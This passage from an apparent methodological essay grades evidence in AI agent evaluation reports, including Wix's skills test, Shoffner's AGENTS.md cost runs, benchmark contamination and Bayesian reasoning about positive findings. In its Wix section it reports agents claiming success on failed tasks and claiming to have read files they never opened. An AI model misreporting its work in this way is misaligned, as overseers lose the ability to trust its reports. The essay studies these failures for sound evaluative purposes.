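For more sensitive material, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. The department also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Some AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but a promise of access is not a result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The public benefits only if the evaluators can publish what they find, including bad news. Companies also have reason to care about this, because a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

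The third objection is that publishing a test can ruin it. Once the questions are online, developers may train on them by accident or on purpose, and a high score no longer shows how a model handles new problems. ISED therefore recommends keeping part of a test private and comparing the scores on the two parts. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 public questions right and 65 of 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is

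$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{100}+\frac{0.65\times0.35}{100}}\approx0.062,$$

so the gap of 15 points is 2.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that the model had seen the public questions or something close to them, provided that the authors divided the questions at random. If they had kept the hardest ones private, the same gap would mean little.

NIST is trying a version of this on a larger scale. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a programme that grades models on data they have not seen. It begins with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it doesn't yet help with claims about agents.

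Private questions, however, make outside checking harder. Penfield Labs could find 99 faulty answers in a memory benchmark only because the benchmark was public. An independent body that holds the questions can run the test for any developer and let a few reviewers inspect the answer key. It can also publish old questions when it replaces them, so that outsiders can check them for errors.

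## A procedure for grading a claim, applied to two practitioner reports

The guidance from NIST and the international network is voluntary, so readers will often have to judge an agent report from whatever its author chose to publish. The checks from the earlier cases work best in a fixed order, because the first few are quick and sometimes settle the matter:

1. State the exact claim, including which systems it compares and on what kind of task. One report usually makes several claims, and they can deserve different grades.
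2. Find the denominator and the number of runs, or work them out from the percentages, and calculate an interval.
3. Check the comparison and its cost. Both systems should have had the same tasks, the same budget and the same amount of tuning.
4. Check who or what decided that a run had succeeded, and how often that grader is wrong.
5. Count what else the team tried, including discarded versions and repaired tasks.
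6. Note who gains from the result. An interest is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't make a number wrong.
7. Look for independent evidence.
8. Grade each claim, then decide how far to act on it, given what a mistake would cost.

A reader can stop grading MIT NANDA's 95 percent figure at the second step, because most of the organisations included in it had never run a pilot.

### Four grades of evidence

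Stephanie Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, published in August 2026, offers a grading scale designed for mixed sources. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records, 29 benchmark records and 17 cases from systems that Jarmak operates.

| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Strong | A controlled comparison, validated benchmark result or similarly specific measurement of the claim itself |
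| Directional | Support for a mechanism or the direction of an effect, but not for its size or the whole recommendation |
| Corroborating | Case reports and practitioner accounts showing that something is plausible, but not how common it is |
| Null or conflicting | A result that did not show the expected effect, or that limits another claim |

Jarmak grades claims rather than documents, so the 100 practitioner records don't have individual grades. A record counts as corroborating evidence unless it reports a sufficiently specific measurement. Accounts of the same incident share an "independence key" and count once, so the three trade articles with nearly identical openings about the MIT report would count as one record. A practice supported only by practitioner records needs at least two with different keys to pass the review's admission gate.

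The grades are still one person's judgement. Jarmak audited 12 items, most of which had rested on a single synthesis graded strong, and lowered six grades because the source had shown a hazard or a related result rather than the remedy. No outside grader had checked the scale by publication, though Jarmak released 20 practices with the grades hidden so that others could grade them.

### Wix's 250 runs

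Wix, which makes software for building websites, published *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* in May 2026. Its technical writers wanted to know whether agents do better with skills or with ordinary documentation. The agents built extensions with Wix's command-line tools or wrote scripts for its APIs. They worked from the original documentation, an improved version, or the skills that Wix ships with its tools, and each task ran three times in each condition. The table shows the results for the improved documentation.

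| Tasks | Compared with | Completion | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Original documentation | 87% against 67% | 35% fewer | 9% less |
| Command line | Skills | 85% against 78% | 10% fewer | 8% less |
| APIs | Skills | 80% against 80% | 41% more | 31% less |

(The 41 percent is the same result as the 29 percent fewer tokens that Wix reported for skills, since 1/0.71 is 1.41.)

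Three conditions with three runs each make nine runs per task. Nine doesn't divide 250, so either Wix rounded the total (28 tasks would make 252 runs) or some runs are missing. Wix also doesn't report the number of runs behind each percentage, but the counting method from the Vercel case can give a minimum. If improved documentation and skills faced the same command-line tasks three times each, the smallest number of runs per condition that gives both 85 and 78 percent is 27, with 23 and 21 completed. The lead would then be two runs. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the 95 percent interval for the difference is −13 to +28 points. Even with 84 runs per condition, the most that 28 tasks allow, the interval would be about −5 to +19.

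The comparison was also uneven. The writers studied the agents' failures and repaired the documentation, for instance by adding a missing method call to a code sample, but they left the skills as shipped. One skill had code snippets without an export declaration, so the code wouldn't build. Another told agents to use a React-based library when the project template used Wix's own alternative. The writers could have repaired those errors too. Because they tested repaired documentation against unrepaired skills, their results can't show which format is better. The rise from 67 to 87 percent has a related weakness, because the writers seem to have measured it on the same tasks whose failures they had fixed.

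A bigger problem is that Wix asked the agent to judge, after each run, whether it had completed the task. *CodeActionBench* (2026), in which agents write code to control robots, shows how self-grading can inflate a score. According to an automatic verifier, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 37 of 75 attempts. It claimed success on 36 of those and on 13 of the 38 failures, so its self-graded success rate would have been 65 percent instead of 49. GPT-6 Astra's would have been 76 percent instead of 73. Self-grading can therefore also distort comparisons between agents, because it can raise some scores more than others.

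Agents also misreport how much work they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80 percent of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Wix, however, recorded tokens, turns and time automatically, so those figures don't depend on the agents' own verdicts.

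The writers had an interest in the outcome. They maintain the documentation, and they described other teams' skills as "a parallel documentation layer" growing outside their control. But they also published results that favour skills. Agents used 30 to 50 percent fewer tokens with the skill than with the documentation on tasks where it matched the product.

Independent studies support part of the explanation. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills on ten requirements each, graded by automated tests. The average share of tests passed was 76.6 percent without skills and 76.9 percent with them. Four skills helped significantly and two did harm, but at a 5 percent threshold, chance alone could produce about five such results among 98 useless skills. The run records are more persuasive than this count. They show that agents sometimes followed a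 skill's template even where it contradicted the task, for example by putting required files in the wrong place. Wix had seen something similar. Once a skill had prescribed a route, agents were less likely to look for a simpler one.

Skills can also help a lot. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that curated skills raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Like Han and colleagues' study, it compared skills with no skills, so neither study tests skills against documentation. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran tasks from that benchmark with nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of those reversals are probably due to chance, but they are a reason not to generalise from Wix's test, which doesn't name its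 model.

The claim that errors in skills and documentation waste agents' effort gets a directional grade, because the examples show the mechanism and Han and colleagues found a similar one. The claim that improved documentation works better than skills gets only a corroborating grade. It may be true of Wix's products, but a lead of perhaps two self-graded runs, after only one of the two was repaired, isn't enough to establish it.

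### Shoffner's 52 runs

In *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't*, Wes Shoffner tested whether agents use fewer tokens on a software project when it includes files written for them. Shoffner had built a scanner that scores projects on how easily agents can understand them, and Shoffner's firm sells website audits that cover "agent readiness", so a positive result would have been good for business.

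The test used two copies of one of Shoffner's own projects. One copy had three extra files, including an AGENTS.md, and scored 95 out of 100 on the scanner, while the other scored 66. Claude Code answered questions about the code, such as which function creates a certain kind of identifier. Shoffner had found the correct answers by hand and graded each run by matching text. Shoffner also alternated which copy went first, which mattered because the first run in every batch cost more.

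| Test | Runs | Average cost without files | Average cost with files | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 12 | $0.137 | $0.133 | −3% |
| Hard question | 10 | $0.168 | $0.145 | −14% |
| Hard question, shorter AGENTS.md | 10 | $0.148 | $0.164 | +11% |
| Project read remotely | 10 | $0.167 | $0.194 | +17% |
| Project read remotely, README mentions AGENTS.md | 10 | $0.159 | $0.207 | +30% |

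All 52 answers were correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the files help an agent succeed. On the hard question, the files at first appeared to reduce the average number of new tokens the agent took in by 42 percent, from 9,387 to 5,444. Shoffner stopped believing this figure after pooling all ten runs of that question without the files, because their token counts ranged from 2,554 to 15,417.

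Shoffner withdrew the 42 percent because the averages with the files fell inside that range. The conclusion is right, but the reason isn't quite, since averages vary less than single runs and a real difference between averages can easily lie inside the range of single runs. The standard error is a better test. The ten runs have a standard deviation of about 4,700 tokens, so the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of

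$$4700\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx 2970.$$

The observed gap of 3,943 tokens is only 1.3 times that. We would need about 40 runs of each version to reliably detect a true reduction of 42 percent, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

In the last two rows of the table, the agent never opened AGENTS.md, yet runs on the copy that contained it cost 17 and 30 percent more. Differences of that size can evidently arise by chance. Much of the variation came from one decision late in the run, when the agent either read a 713-line file in full or searched it for the relevant part.

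Shoffner wrote down the thresholds for success and failure before the first run, decided to publish whatever the results, and reported all five tests. These steps protect well against presenting one lucky result as the whole experiment. However, Shoffner didn't publish the thresholds themselves, and the code wasn't public when the post came out, so readers have to take these steps on trust. Yang and Shi's dated public plan was easier to verify.

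The post also misreports the ETH Zurich study by Gloaguen and colleagues. It says that machine-generated files made agents worse on "five of eight tasks", but the study found lower success in five of eight combinations of an agent and a task set, and the overall effect was not significant.

Other studies found conflicting effects on cost. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 code changes from ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and median output tokens fell by 17 percent, but median total tokens barely changed. They did not fully test whether the code was correct. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agent-written files raised costs by 20 percent or more. Shoffner's experiment is too imprecise to favour either result.

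The claim that these files save money therefore gets a null grade from Shoffner's data, which is not evidence that they save nothing. One observation gets a corroborating grade: Claude Code read only the first 60 lines of a 142-line AGENTS.md and so missed the section most relevant to the hard question. Shoffner's account is more trustworthy than Wix's because it used a better grader and a fairer comparison, but it supports fewer conclusions about what to do.

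### How likely a positive finding is to be true

Suppose a report does find a significant improvement. The probability that the improvement is real depends on the experiment's power, its false-positive rate and the prior, which is the probability that the claim was true before anyone tested it:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\text{power}\times\text{prior}}{\text{power}\times\text{prior}+\text{false-positive rate}\times(1-\text{prior})}.$$

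*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous in medicine. Imagine 100 proposed improvements to an agent, of which 20 really work, so the prior is 0.2. With a power of 0.3, tests detect six of the 20. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, they also give positive results for four of the 80 that don't work. Six of the ten positive findings are true, so the probability that a positive finding is true is 0.6.

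Unreported trials can raise the false-positive rate to 0.3, which takes seven independent trials in total (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). Then 24 of the 80 useless ideas pass, and only six of the 30 positive findings are true, so the probability that a positive finding is true is 0.2. This assumes that the extra trials add false positives without making a real improvement easier to detect. If all seven were fresh tests of the same idea, they would detect a real improvement 92 percent of the time, and the probability that a positive finding is true would be 0.43.

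A power of 0.3 isn't especially pessimistic for agent experiments. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment with 17 tasks and three runs per task detected a true 15-point difference only 13 percent of the time. The prior is harder to choose. Han and colleagues' results suggest a low prior for a public skill picked at random, while Li and colleagues' results suggest a much higher one for a skill that experts selected for the task.

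Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but objected that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence a good study provides. The formula is also crude because it treats a p-value of 0.049 the same as one of 0.0001. It is more useful for identifying what would change one's mind than for calculating an exact probability.

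Replication changes it a lot, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed. After a first positive result, 0.6 becomes the new prior. If an independent team with the same power and an honest 5 percent false-positive rate also gets a positive result, the probability is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.05\times0.4}=0.9.$$

For the finding that started at 0.2 because of unreported trials, the same replication raises the probability to 0.6.

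### Matching the evidence to the decision

Whether a probability of 0.2 or 0.6 is high enough depends on what the reader plans to do. If an action uses an amount c of some resource whether or not the claim is true, and saves an amount b of it if the claim is true, the action is worthwhile on average when the claim's probability of being true is above c/b.

One claim is that a short AGENTS.md saves developers time. Suppose that writing one for a single project takes two hours and would save 20 if the claim is true. The trial is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1, so even the finding with a probability of 0.2 justifies it. Now suppose that a company is considering requiring the file in every project, which would take 1,000 hours and save 1,500 if the claim is true. The requirement is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.67, so the replicated finding at 0.9 justifies it but a single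 positive study at 0.6 doesn't.

The trial also gives the team data from its own project and lets it delete the file if it doesn't help. A binding rule is harder to reverse, and it covers people whose projects may be nothing like the ones in the study.

On the evidence above, a company could reasonably fix known errors in its documentation and skills now, and put the most important instructions at the top of AGENTS.md. It would have little reason to stop using skills because of Wix's 7-point gap, or to pay a consultant who promises a fixed reduction in token use.

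Weak evidence can justify more than a trial when a failure would be severe and the precaution takes little effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ranks limiting the damage an agent can do as the most consequential practice, although the incident evidence consists of two practitioner reports, one of them about a deleted database. Two reports can't show how often this happens, but a company can check whether a single login can alter both its live data and its backups, separate the two, and test that a forbidden change fails. Waiting for strong evidence would delay many of the most urgent precautions, because among the 52 practices that Jarmak ranked by urgency, the correlation between urgency and having any strong evidence was −0.004.

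### False assurance and useful experience

A report can pass every check and still mislead, so passing means only that the reader has found no reason to reject the claim. Shoffner's experiment had matched copies, thresholds set in advance and a reliable grader. But in the remote tests, the prompt gave a source-code folder as an example of a path the agent could open, which probably steered the agent away from the documentation. Shoffner discovered this by reading the logs, and a reader who saw only the table of costs would have missed it.

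The procedure has no total score, which reduces one kind of false assurance because an author's reputation can't offset an unfair comparison, as it can in the Garousi checklist. Readers will still disagree about grades, as Jarmak's six corrections out of 12 suggest, so it helps to write down the reason for each grade where others can challenge it.

Practitioners may have the opposite worry, that academics will use such a list to dismiss what engineers have learned on the job. That would misuse the first step, which separates what someone saw from what they concluded about agents in general. Wix's writers would need a confidence interval to claim that documentation usually beats skills, but not to know that code without the export declaration won't build. An engineer who has watched an agent fail often knows how it failed and what would prevent it. A corroborating grade lets readers use that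 knowledge without assuming that anyone has measured how common the failure is.
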